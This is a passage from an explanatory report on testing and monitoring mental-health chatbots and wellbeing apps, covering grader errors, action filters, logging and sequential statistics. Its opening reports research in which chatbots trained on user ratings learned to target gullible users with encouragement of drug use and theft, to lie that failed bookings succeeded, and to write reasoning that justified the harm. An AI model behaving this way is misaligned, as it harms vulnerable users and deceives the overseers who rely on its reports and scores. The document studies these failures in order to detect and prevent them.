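In the therapy part of the experiment, a user describes a temptation, such as taking drugs or stealing, and the chatbot gives a single reply. A second language model plays the user and rates the reply. Some users, whom the researchers call gameable, approve of replies that encourage the harmful wish. A short background description hints that these users are gullible or rely too much on the chatbot. The other users come across as independent and prefer sound advice. After each round of conversations, training makes the chatbot more likely to give replies like those rated well and less likely to give replies like those rated badly.

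When all the users were gameable, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage drug use, violence and theft. When only 2% were gameable, it learned to encourage the same behavior in those users and kept giving suitable advice to the other 98%. It did this without being instructed to single anyone out, because giving each group responses it approved of earned the highest total rating, and the background descriptions were enough to tell the groups apart. The result also held when the descriptions did not call the gameable users gullible.

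Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of safeguard. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little, even when they made up 75% of it. Using another language model to remove harmful-looking conversations before training worked better, but none of the four versions was reliably best. In the therapy setting, the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that got through. In a travel-booking task, the chatbot had learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. With filtering, it stopped doing this but learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which is harder to spot.

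Standard public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) mostly missed this harm. The harmful models often scored no worse than the original, and when 2% of users were gameable, the difference disappeared. Adding safety examples improved the benchmark scores without making the therapy replies much safer, so a developer relying on the scores would have been falsely reassured.

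Such a pattern is easy to miss in an average. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful replies to 90% of a vulnerable 2% of users and to nobody else. Its overall rate of harm is 1.8%, and a random sample of 50 conversations has a 40% chance of containing no harmful replies. A test on 50 vulnerable users would find harmful replies to about 45 of them. But if the test prompts leave out the cues the chatbot uses to recognise these users, even a million prompts may produce no harmful replies.

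The experiment cannot show how often this happens in practice, because real people may not rate replies as the simulated users did. Williams and colleagues respond that the problem could arise even if only a small minority did. They got similar results with larger models, and they cite a study from the same period in which models trained on real annotators' ratings learned to mislead those annotators, though in lower-stakes tasks.

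Later tests of released chatbots suggest that the most blatant harms have become rarer. The research organisation Transluce reported in August 2026 that recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. But these tests did not involve training a model on user ratings, so they don't show whether such training would still produce targeted harm.

### Building a test

Transluce's evaluation is a useful example of how to run such a test. The first step is to define the behaviour as something a reader can find in a reply, such as discouraging the user from seeing a friend, rather than as an outcome such as dependence. Transluce worked with more than 30 clinical experts to define 14 behaviours. Half have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The others are less clear-cut, such as helping with a story about suicide when details suggest the story is about the user.

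The tester then needs long conversations. Those with real users are the most realistic, but reading them intrudes on people's privacy, and they differ from one chatbot to the next. A simulated user can talk to every model under the same conditions without putting anyone at risk. Transluce ran 157 simulated users against 77 versions of models from eight developers, producing more than 50,000 conversations, or roughly four for each pairing of user and version. The conversations averaged about 20 messages. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information on how people discuss mental health with their chatbots, which helped make the simulated users more realistic. The simulated users may still differ from real people, for instance by explaining their troubles more clearly or readily.

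A language model usually grades the conversations, because there can be a million messages, too many for clinicians to read. Clinicians should grade a sample without seeing the model's verdicts, and the sample has to include conversations that the model passed. Finally, auditors should report the results separately for groups such as teenagers, isolated people and speakers of each language, with the number of conversations behind each figure.

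Transluce found that the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Models were not generally safer in the consumer apps than through the developer interface, apart from the apps' banners pointing to crisis services. All the simulated users were in crisis, so the results are weak evidence about attachment that grows slowly in someone who seems fine.

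### How OpenAI defines and scores emotional reliance

OpenAI has had a separate test for that slower harm since October 2025. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) defines emotional reliance as a pattern of use in which someone shows signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. More than 170 clinicians helped with this and related work by writing ideal answers, rating replies and advising on the approach.

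OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model at the time. A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model.

| Test | August 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Self-harm: intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

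The table's measure is called "not_unsafe". A language model checks each reply for content that OpenAI's policies disallow, and the score is the share of replies in which it finds none. A dull or unhelpful reply can pass. The score does not measure whether any user became less dependent, because the test grades only what the chatbot writes, and the definition of reliance describes a person's life over time.

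OpenAI also measured the improvement in two other ways, and both gave smaller figures than the automated test, in which failures on emotional reliance fell by 95%. OpenAI estimated that these failures fell by about 80% in recent real conversations. Clinicians who compared replies to difficult conversations found 42% fewer undesirable ones, although they were comparing against the older GPT-4o.

The automated test probably gives the most flattering figure. OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a new model with different weaknesses would tend to look better. OpenAI also used the same written guides to teach the model and to track its performance. A model can learn the style of reply that scores well under these guides without helping people in ways the guides don't cover.

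Even the clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of verdicts. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, and how much depends on how many replies they approved. Suppose two clinicians agree on 74% of verdicts. If each approves half the replies, their agreement is 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If each approves 80%, it is only 0.19, because they would agree more often by chance. An automated score of 97.6% therefore cannot be read as the share of replies that clinicians would approve.

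OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), and 0.15% of a billion users would be about 1.5 million people.

### Scores from 2026

OpenAI's newer tests let the conversation develop. A simulated user reacts to each reply and tries to draw out a bad one, and the grader checks every reply, where the standard tests check only the last. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an update to ChatGPT in August, gives these scores for two new models and the one they replaced:

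| Share of replies without a violation | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 99.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

High percentages make these changes look smaller than they are. For Sol, the rate of violations on emotional reliance rose from 1.1% to 3.9%. If violations occurred independently across replies, the share of 20-reply conversations with at least one violation would have risen from 20% to 55%. Violations probably cluster, which would make both figures lower. OpenAI treats only Sol's self-harm result as a statistically significant decline, and it saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tested the model on live traffic. It is investigating why the two kinds of test gave different results.

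The August 2026 test is harder than the October 2025 test and counts every reply, so the lower score (96.1%, compared with 97.6%) does not show a decline. OpenAI warns against comparing scores across system cards because policies, graders and data all change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) replaces "not_unsafe" with a "safe completion rate" that covers the model's actions as well as its words. On this measure, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories for users under 18, including emotional reliance.

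OpenAI's two October cards, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), cover the simulated-user tests and MentalHealthBench. OpenAI developed this open benchmark with more than 80 licensed experts to measure whether replies are helpful as well as safe. It includes everyday stress and difficult relationships, which most earlier tests left out to focus on emergencies.

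Comparing companies is harder still, because a score based on a company's own policies rises if the company relaxes them, even if its chatbot's replies stay the same. Transluce's figures are a better basis for comparing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because Transluce used the same simulated users and the same 14 behaviours for all three.

Outsiders can also judge a company's product very differently from the company itself. In October 2026, five weeks after the Astra card, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Common Sense Media had found failures in five key areas. A model can improve on its predecessor and still pose an unacceptable risk, and OpenAI's comparison shows only the improvement.

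### When the grader looks for something rare

Suppose a grader searches ordinary traffic for users who show emotional reliance. Its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 99%, which means a false-alarm rate of 1%. With OpenAI's estimate of 0.15%, 100,000 users would divide like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows reliance | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| Does not | about 999 | about 98,851 | 99,850 |

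Only 135 of about 1,134 flags, or 12%, are correct. If the developer simply counted flags, it would report that 1.1% of users showed reliance, more than seven times the true figure.

A developer who knows the grader's error rates can correct the count:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate).

Here that is (1.134% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), which gives back 0.15%. But the correction needs a very accurate false-alarm rate. If the developer assumes 1%, the estimate drops to 0.04% when the real rate is 0.9% and rises to 0.26% when it is 1.1%. To measure the rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, clinicians would have to assess about 38,000 users who show no reliance. OpenAI likewise says that small differences in measurement can significantly change its own estimates.

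Checking the flagged cases with a second grader helps if the two graders make unrelated mistakes. If the second grader had the same error rates as the first, about 132 flags would remain and 92% of them would be correct, but the pair would catch only 81% of users who show reliance. But two language models are likely to share mistakes. Both may mistake a fond joke for attachment, or miss a user who never mentions loneliness but talks to the chatbot until four every morning.

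Reading the chatbot's reasoning is not a reliable check either. When Williams and colleagues had their trained models write out their reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. A grader that relied on it would have approved those replies.

### Using a grader's score as the reward

Grading errors matter more if the score also trains the model, because the model learns to find and repeat whatever the grader wrongly approves. In *HealthCraft*, Dent (2026) studied a grader of this kind in a simulated emergency department, where a language model reads patient records and places orders. A developer training a chatbot on automated safety scores would face the same problem.

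HealthCraft has 195 tasks with 2,255 pass-or-fail criteria, 515 of them safety-critical. A run that fails any safety-critical criterion gets a reward of 0, and any other run gets a reward equal to the share of criteria it meets. Claude Opus 4.6 failed at least one safety-critical criterion in 27.5% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 34.0%.

The rule is only as strict as the grader, even though it looks like a hard exclusion. Dent took 44 criteria that a language model had judged and rechecked them with fixed rules against the log of what had happened. The two methods disagreed on 63 of 264 verdicts. In 46 of these disagreements, the language model had passed a run for an action that was not in the log.

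Suppose a reckless run meets every criterion except one safety-critical one, and the grader misses that failure 30% of the time. The run earns an average reward of 0.3. A cautious run that meets all the safety-critical criteria but only a quarter of the total earns 0.25, so training would favour the reckless one. With an unreliable grader, meeting other criteria can again outweigh a safety failure, despite the exclusion.

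Dent identifies another obstacle to using the score for training. Ten extra tasks tested whether models would withhold treatment when it was wrong, and in a small pilot the models met 92.9% of the criteria. Dent suspects that they had already learned to avoid the listed mistakes, so rewarding them for doing so would teach them little about judgement. In the same pilot, they ordered an insulin infusion in four of six runs for a patient whose condition made it harmful. A chatbot developer would face the same problem with a criterion such as "does not tell the user to stop seeing friends", which nearly every reply passes, including those that encourage dependence in subtler ways.

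The software around the test can also distort the scores. After Dent fixed six faults in this software, GPT-5.4's average reward rose from 0.26 to 0.55 and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 0.73 to 0.63. Dent did not train any models on the score and presents HealthCraft as a tool for evaluation. For facts recorded in a log, such as whether the app displayed a crisis number, a fixed rule is a safer source of reward than a language model's rating.

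### Replies, conversations and people

No single method covers the whole path from a chatbot's words to a change in someone's life.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| One reply to a fixed conversation | Whether a new version repeats a known mistake | How the conversation would have continued |
| Long conversation with a simulated user | Whether the chatbot gives way under pressure | Whether a real person would have come to harm |
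| Sample of live conversations | How often bad replies occur in normal use | What happens when the user is not chatting |
| Randomised trial over several weeks | Average effects on loneliness or dependence | Harm that is very rare or takes longer to appear |

The first three can give conflicting results for the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares GPT-5.1 Instant with the October 2025 version of its predecessor. The newer model did slightly worse on emotional reliance, both in prepared tests and on live traffic. On delusions, psychosis and mania, it did slightly worse in the prepared tests but slightly better on live traffic. The prepared conversations are typically very long and already contain bad replies from earlier models, so they measure how a chatbot behaves after a conversation has gone wrong. Live traffic consists mostly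 of easier cases.

Live measurements are also noisy. If 0.03% of messages show signs of reliance and 5% of the replies to them are bad, a million messages contain about 15 bad replies. If a new version produced 20, the difference could easily be due to chance. OpenAI therefore had low confidence in most of these early results.

Only studies of people can show whether a chatbot makes them lonelier or more dependent. The two trials described earlier, which lasted three weeks and a month, found little lasting change on average. OpenAI has also studied the question with the MIT Media Lab, and its *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) presents a report on emotional use of ChatGPT and a randomised trial.

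People who are already lonely may use a chatbot more. A trial can account for this by randomly assigning people to different chatbots or to no chatbot, but not by comparing heavy and light users within one group.

Small average effects in trials do not contradict the large differences in Transluce's results. Transluce simulated users in crisis, who are rare in a general trial. If 0.15% of participants showed signs of emotional reliance, a trial with 1,000 people would include one or two of them on average, with a 22% chance of including none. A trial that recruited isolated people would have a better chance of detecting harm to them. Harm can also build up over months even if every reply passes a policy test, as with the warm nightly replies described earlier.

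A chatbot can also change before a trial of it ends. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June 2026 and replaced it in August, so a 90-day trial of the May version would have continued after ChatGPT users had switched to a newer version. A developer could address this by randomly assigning consenting users to the old or new version and comparing the two groups' dependence scores after 90 days.

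## Blocking unsafe actions and monitoring the live system

A policy that passed every test before release can still choose a forbidden action, because of a software fault, a situation missing from its training data, or something it has learned since. An action filter between the policy and the user removes forbidden actions before the system carries them out. A monitor measures what happens to users afterwards and alerts staff to harms that the rules failed to prevent.

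### The rule list and the order of checks

A filter is a list of rules that marks each action as allowed or forbidden in the current state. *Safe* actions then share the probability that the policy gave to forbidden ones. In the formula from *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022), each allowed action a gets the probability

π(a | s) / (total probability of all allowed actions),

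and each forbidden action gets 0. If the rules allow nothing, a default policy takes over.

Suppose the larger invented app would send an exercise prompt 50% of the time, send a sleep tip 30% of the time and stay silent otherwise. If a rule forbids the exercise prompt, the formula raises the sleep tip to 60% and silence to 40%, so the chance of receiving any prompt falls only from 80% to 60%. If the filter instead let the policy choose and replaced a forbidden choice with silence, that chance would fall to 30%. Replacement is therefore more cautious when the harm comes from too many prompts.

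*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) calls these designs action masking and action replacement. It also describes action projection, which changes a forbidden action to the nearest allowed one, for example by reducing a dose of 12 units to the maximum of 10. Projection rarely makes sense for messages, because there is no obvious distance between them. In tests on a simulated pendulum and drone, replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. The survey found 47 earlier studies of such methods, none in health care. A hard guarantee requires a model that covers every safety-relevant consequence of an action, and nobody has such a model of a person's mood.

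The larger app could check its rules in this order:

1. If the user's latest message suggests immediate danger, show the crisis contact, alert the clinician on call, switch to fixed replies and skip the other checks.
2. If a clinician has not yet made contact after an earlier crisis, send nothing.
3. If the user may be driving, or has had 10 prompts in the past 7 days, send nothing.
4. If today's answer about distress is missing, treat the day as distressed.
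5. If the day counts as distressed and the user has had 3 prompts on such days in the past 30 days, send nothing.
6. Otherwise, let the policy choose.

The system should check for a crisis before it applies the weekly cap. Otherwise, someone who had already had 10 prompts that week and then wrote about wanting to die would get no response. The crisis contact should not count towards the cap.

Silence is a suitable default for a prompting app, but a chatbot needs a fixed reply written by clinicians. For an insulin adviser, giving no insulin can be as dangerous as giving too much, so clinicians have to define a safe default for each patient. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the policy outputs a ranked list of actions and the filter carries out the highest-ranked safe one. If every action on the list is unsafe, the filter picks a safe action that isn't on it.

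The filter also has to run immediately before delivery. In Oralytics, the toothbrushing trial, each phone stored a schedule of prompts for all the remaining days so that it could keep working without contact with the server. A wellbeing app that did this could send a prompt on Thursday that it had approved on Monday, before the user became distressed. The phone therefore needs its own copy of the rules and a count of recent prompts.

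Referral to a person works only if someone is available. The detector in the small invented example flags an average of 6.6 days per user per month. With 1,000 users, that is about 220 flags a day, which would take clinicians 37 hours to review at ten minutes each. The app should therefore respond to ordinary distress with a cautious automatic rule and refer users to a clinician only when they show signs of danger or prolonged deterioration. The developer also has to decide what the app does if the clinician on call does not respond. For example, it could keep the crisis contact on the screen and alert a second clinician after ten minutes.

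### Recording both the proposed and the executed action

When a filter blocks a prompt, the log should record both the prompt that the policy proposed and the fact that the user received none. Suppose the policy in the small example proposes a prompt on all six distressed days in a month, and the filter blocks three. A log of only the executed actions would show three prompts, the same as for a policy that proposed only three. But if the filter failed, the first policy would incur a cost of 6 units and the second would stay at 3. A growing share of blocked proposals is therefore an early warning that the policy is relying more on the filter.

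Logging only the proposed actions would distort what the program learns. On a distressed day, a delivered prompt earns 2 points and incurs 1 unit of cost, while a blocked prompt earns no points and incurs no cost. If half the prompts were blocked and the program credited both results to "prompt", it would estimate that a prompt earns 1 point and incurs half a unit of cost. A developer who used this estimate to decide whether the app still needed the filter would expect a monthly cost of 3 units without it, when the true figure is 6.

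According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the part of the program that estimates values should learn from the executed action. But Krasowski and colleagues add that algorithms that update the policy using only its own recent choices may work better with the proposed action. In their experiments, training improved when the program lost reward each time the filter intervened. Without such a penalty, a policy may never learn to avoid forbidden actions, because the filter always corrects them. The filter then has to stay in place after training.

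Off-policy evaluation must use the probability of the executed action after filtering. If the policy would stay silent with probability 20% but the filter blocks every prompt, the probability of silence is 100%. Dividing by 20% instead would give that record five times too much weight.

| What to log | What it allows someone to check |
|---|---|
| The state as the app recorded it at the time, including estimated values | Whether the rules received the right information |
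| Proposed action and its probability | What the policy would do without the filter |
| The rule that blocked it, if any | Whether the filter worked as written |
| Executed action and its probability after filtering | Learning and off-policy evaluation |
| Delivery, timed by the phone's own clock | Whether the user received it |
| Versions of the policy, rules and detector, and the random seed | Whether someone else can reproduce the decision |

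The first row is easy to get wrong. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes a HeartSteps trial in which step counts sometimes reached the program too late. The program filled the gaps with estimates, but the real counts later overwrote them, so nobody could reconstruct some of the program's decisions. An audit of a distress limit would fail in the same way if the app replaced "no answer today" with an answer the user gave the next morning.

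Versions matter because software changes even during trials. During MiWaves, the cannabis trial, the developers fixed a fault that had given the program the wrong time of day and assigned the corrected program a new version number. The MiWaves and Oralytics teams also used the stored data to recalculate their programs' parameters after each update and confirmed that they matched the logs.

### SAFE_DTx: a filter tested on simulated patients

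*SAFE_DTx* (Rim, 2026) proposes a design for digital therapeutics that separates prediction from safety rules. One module predicts the patient's short-term response to each possible exercise or message and estimates how certain each prediction is. The other removes every action that breaks a rule defined by medical experts, then picks the remaining action with the best predicted response. If the prediction is too uncertain, the system uses the lowest-risk treatment that clinicians have validated and flags the patient on a clinician's dashboard. If the patient reports suicidal thoughts, the system's only action is to call for human help.

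This separation lets clinicians check the rules without understanding the prediction model. The evidence that the system is safe is much weaker. Rim simulated 100 patients with depression for 56 days and ran each strategy 50 times. The comparison strategies were a fixed schedule and a "greedy" strategy with no safety rules, which always chose whatever had historically given the best long-term result.

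| Strategy | Completed sessions | Completion rate | Unsafe days |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE_DTx | 1,146 | 88.8% | 0 |
| Greedy | 2,098 | 41.1% | 2,895 (51.7%) |
| Fixed schedule | 2,034 | 72.6% | 1,227 (21.9%) |

The text reports SAFE_DTx's 89% completion rate as the highest engagement, but its patients completed the fewest sessions, about 11 each compared with 20 or 21 under the other strategies. The percentages imply that SAFE_DTx offered about 1,290 sessions, compared with 2,800 on the fixed schedule. A programme can raise its completion rate by offering sessions only when patients are likely to accept, which may be good care but doesn't increase total engagement.

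The paper is also inconsistent about the comparison strategies. One passage reports adverse events in more than 50% of the greedy strategy's *runs*, and another reports incidents on more than half of its treatment *days*. If 52% of patient-days were unsafe, almost every run with 100 patients would contain an incident. The paper calls the fixed schedule safe, although 22% of its days were unsafe.

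The lack of violations shows mainly that the software applied its rules. Rim designed both the safety framework and the simulator, in which overly frequent or intense sessions can make mood drop sharply, so rules against such sessions are bound to look good. If real patients deteriorated for a reason the simulator leaves out, such as feeling abandoned when sessions stopped, the test would not reveal it. Rim presents the simulation as an illustration rather than clinical evidence, and proposes testing the system on past records, then having clinicians review its suggestions, then running a randomised trial.

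### A chatbot behind guardrails

Woebot Health tested filters for a chatbot with real users in a two-week trial in late 2023. Campellone, Flom and colleagues randomly assigned 160 adults to a version of Woebot that used a language model or to one with scripted rules. They published the results in 2025 in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*.

In the generative version, a classifier screened every incoming message for signs that the user intended to harm themselves or others, or had recently done so. If it found any, the app withheld the message from the language model and offered a list of helplines. Another classifier steered off-topic messages back to the exercise. The model's instructions forbade diagnoses and medical advice, and software checked each reply for banned words and correct formatting before the user saw it.

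Members of the study team reviewed all 2,207 generated replies after the trial and found no breach of the rules against advice, diagnosis, offensive language and off-topic answers. They noted four other undesirable replies. Three were in Spanish, to a user who had written in Spanish. The fourth went to a user who said only that they felt hungover. It said that feeling hungover often comes from drinking too much, which "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The reply passed because no rule covered making light of drinking.

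There were no serious adverse events, but the trial was small and the participants were at relatively low risk. It excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent. If we treat the 81 users of the generative version as independent, finding no breaches is compatible with breaches affecting up to 3.6% of users. The review covered what the chatbot wrote, so it could not show how many worrying messages from users the input classifier missed. A message expressing hopelessness without any intent to act would fall outside that classifier's definition. Woebot Health funded the trial and employed all its authors. They suggest a later study that removes one safeguard at a time to measure how much each contributes.

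### Monitoring in Oralytics and MiWaves

Filters and fallbacks depend on software that can fail. Trella and colleagues describe how two teams monitored reinforcement learning programs in live trials, Oralytics (79 participants for 70 days each) and MiWaves (122 participants for 30 days each). Both systems emailed staff when an automatic check failed. Oralytics staff also looked at a dashboard every day, and MiWaves staff received a daily summary of the past week's decisions.

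The teams sorted problems into three levels:

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Affects participants' experience or makes the data less useful | The MiWaves server ran short of memory, and the system failed |
| Yellow | Stops the program from learning or choosing actions properly | The Oralytics program crashed |
| Green | Staff must document it so that later analyses can allow for it | Some Oralytics phones received blank schedules |

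The fallbacks worked as the teams had planned. The Oralytics program crashed twice. Each time, phones used the latest schedule they had stored, and the team restarted the program the next day. If data were missing or malformed, the program kept the record but did not learn from it. When the MiWaves program could not choose an action, another component sent a prompt with probability 0.5. If an update failed, the program kept its previous decision rules. After two memory failures, the MiWaves team added a low-memory warning. It later went off once, and the team added more memory.

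Some faults reached participants anyway, including the swapped action in MiWaves and the blank schedules in Oralytics. The swap followed the removal of several fraudulent participants on the first day of the trial, and the teams fixed it within a day. Oralytics staff noticed on the dashboard that very few participants had prompts scheduled. The component that collected the schedules had timed out too soon, and its developers fixed the fault on the next working day.

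The severity levels fit these faults poorly. The team treated blank schedules as green, apparently because the learning program itself had worked correctly, even though they left people without prompts. It treated the action meant for someone else as yellow. Neither fault did much damage in these trials, but missing a crisis message or receiving another patient's insulin dose could be fatal. A fault's severity should depend on what happens to the user, whichever component causes it.

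Both teams checked for excessive prompting and never found any, but their thresholds were generous. Oralytics staff looked for participants who were prompted at every decision time in a week, or at none. MiWaves had an automatic alarm for anyone prompted at more than 80% or fewer than 20% of the week's 14 decision times. If a fair coin had decided every prompt, this alarm would have gone off in about 1.3% of participant-weeks, or about six times during the trial. Different prompting probabilities for mornings and evenings could explain why it never went off, but so could a faulty check. A team can test for this by planting faults and confirming that the alarm goes off.

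Trella and colleagues point out that staff can discover a week of excessive prompting only after it has happened. A filter that counts prompts before each decision can prevent it. Monitoring is then easier, because it only has to confirm that the filter works.

### A monitor for wellbeing

The scheme used in these trials covers technical faults. Trella and colleagues count malformed data as a failure of learning but explicitly exclude changes in the population and poor starting values. A harmful policy could therefore pass every check. Suppose the small invented app sends 12 prompts a month on calm days and 3 on distressed days, then learns to send 9 and 6. It still sends 15 prompts, every message arrives and the data are complete, but the monthly cost has doubled from 3 units to 6. The reward would not reveal the problem either. In MiWaves, for example, the reward measured engagement with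 the app and its prompts, so it would rise if unhappy people replied more often.

A wellbeing monitor has to state in advance what it measures, in which groups, what sets off an alarm and what happens next. The thresholds here are invented:

| Measure | Groups | Alarm | Immediate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts on distressed days per user in 30 days, corrected for detector errors | Everyone, each language, new users | Evidence that the average is above 3 | Stop prompts on distressed days and roll back |
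| Distress the day after a prompt, compared with the day after a randomly chosen silence | Everyone, people who are often distressed | Evidence of any increase | Stop prompts in that group; a clinician reviews the records |
| Departures among previously distressed users, compared with a control group | Everyone, each language | Evidence of an excess above 2 percentage points | Pause learning and contact a sample of leavers |
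| Proposals that the filter blocks | Each version of the policy | The share doubles within a week | Pause learning and examine the policy |

Missing daily answers count as distressed days here too, and staff need to see how many there are.

A chatbot monitor also has to be quick. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) measures the false-alarm rate, which is the share of safe conversations flagged, and the detection delay, which is the average fraction of an unsafe conversation that has passed before a correct alarm. An alarm at message 18 of 20 has a delay of 0.9 and may come too late to help. The delay excludes conversations the monitor missed, so a monitor could look fast by catching only the obvious cases. Developers should also report the share of unsafe conversations caught.

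### Why repeated testing misleads

Suppose a developer tests at the 5% level whether a new policy has made users more distressed. If the policy has no effect, a single test gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Testing every week gives chance more opportunities to produce one. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the probability of at least one false alarm when two treatments are equally good and researchers repeatedly test the accumulating data:

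| Tests at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Checking the accumulating data ten times is less likely to raise a false alarm than running ten independent tests, because each check includes the data from all the earlier ones. But the chance of a false alarm still approaches 100% if the checks never stop.

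Frequent false alarms are a safety problem because staff start to ignore alarms. One solution is to fix the number of tests in advance and make each one stricter. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that ten tests at the 1.07% level keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. This suits a trial with ten planned reviews better than a live app, where staff may want to look at the data every day or immediately after a complaint.

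A *confidence sequence* allows them to look whenever they like. An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true value with probability 95% at one sample size, fixed beforehand. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, C₃, … for a true value θ, with

P(θ is in Cₜ for every t) ≥ 95%.

The formula covers all the intervals at once, so stopping at the most alarming moment does not invalidate the result.

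One way to build such a sequence is to keep a running score. Each morning, the developer of the small app picks a random user whom it has not checked before, and finds out whether that user had a prompt on a distressed day the day before. At the limit of 3 units in 30 days, the answer is yes 10% of the time. The score starts at 1. The developer multiplies it by 2 after each yes and by 8/9 after each no. At the limit, the average multiplier is

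0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1,

so the score has no tendency to grow. If the true rate is lower, the score tends to shrink. The probability that such a score *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however many checks the developer makes. Five yeses in the first eight checks would bring it to 22.5 and set off the alarm. If the true rate were 20%, twice the limit, the alarm would take a little over 70 checks on average. Checking 20 users a day would usually reveal the problem within about four days.

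The developer can keep a similar score for every possible rate and discard any rate whose score reaches 20. The rates that remain form the confidence sequence. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) gives this construction in general form as

Cₜ = {θ : Mₜ(θ) < 1/α},

where Mₜ(θ) is the score for rate θ after t checks and α is the permitted error rate, here 5%.

The extra freedom requires more data. At best, a common version is about 1.5 times as wide as an ordinary 95% interval, so it needs more than twice as many observations for the same precision. Some versions are also approximate, and *Anytime-valid inference in N-of-1 trials* (2023) warns that these may be unreliable early on, when a new policy needs the closest watching. The methods in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) are valid at every sample size.

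The developer can also use the sequence to decide what to do when the limit is 3 units. If the whole interval is above 3, the evidence of a breach is strong and the app should roll back. If the whole interval is below 3, the developer can extend the policy to more users. If the interval includes 3, the data are not yet conclusive, so the developer should keep the release small and continue checking. Without this third category, staff could easily mistake the absence of an alarm for evidence of safety.

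Confidence sequences do not correct for testing many groups. If five independent language groups each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is up to 23%. Limiting each group to 1% brings the total back to 5% or less. But real harm in a small group then takes longer to detect, so an early, mild response, such as pausing prompts for that group, may be worth some extra false alarms.

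### Continuing to randomise after release

An alarm can show that users are more distressed without showing why. Suppose the share of distressed days rises from 20% to 30% in December. The cause may be the app, the season, or a change in who joins. Comparing heavily prompted users with the rest would not identify the cause, because the policy chose whom to prompt.

To make the comparison fair, the small app could stay silent on a random one in ten eligible days, whatever the policy would select. If distress is more common the day after a prompt than the day after a random silence, the prompts are the likely cause. If it has risen equally after both, something else probably explains the increase in December, although harm that builds up over many prompts could affect both kinds of day. With true rates of 24% after a prompt and 20% after silence, the developer would need about 7,000 eligible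 days for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a single one-sided test at the 5% level. 1,000 users would provide that much data in a week, but the developer would need somewhat more because days from the same person resemble each other.

Trials of health apps already do this. In the ADAPT trial, the app sent an activity suggestion to people in cardiac rehabilitation with probability 0.5 twice a day. Liu and colleagues used data from this trial to prepare their learning program. Oralytics kept its learned probabilities away from 0 and 1, which let researchers estimate the effect of sending a prompt. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) explain in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* that this range was deliberately restricted to keep the data useful for later analyses.

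Randomising also works with continuous monitoring. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) develops intervals for experiments that a company wants to monitor constantly and stop early if they do harm. *Anytime-valid inference in N-of-1 trials* applies the idea to a single person. This approach could in principle show that prompts harm one user even if they help most others, but with only 30 days of data it would detect only very large harms.

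The app should randomise only among actions that the filter allows. Randomly withholding a crisis contact to measure its effect would be wrong, but the app can randomly choose which three distressed days bring a prompt and still stay within the limit.

Daily randomisation cannot reveal harms that build up slowly, such as prompts or conversations making people dependent over three months. Over that time every user gets nearly the same mixture of prompts and silences, which leaves no comparison group. Detecting such harms requires randomising people rather than days, as in the 90-day comparison of old and new versions suggested earlier for chatbots. Keeping, say, 5% of consenting users on the old version as a control group also shows whether distressed users leave the new version more often. The control group misses any benefit of the new policy, so an ethics board should approve the group's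 size, the length of the comparison, and a rule for ending it early if one group does clearly worse.

### Rolling back

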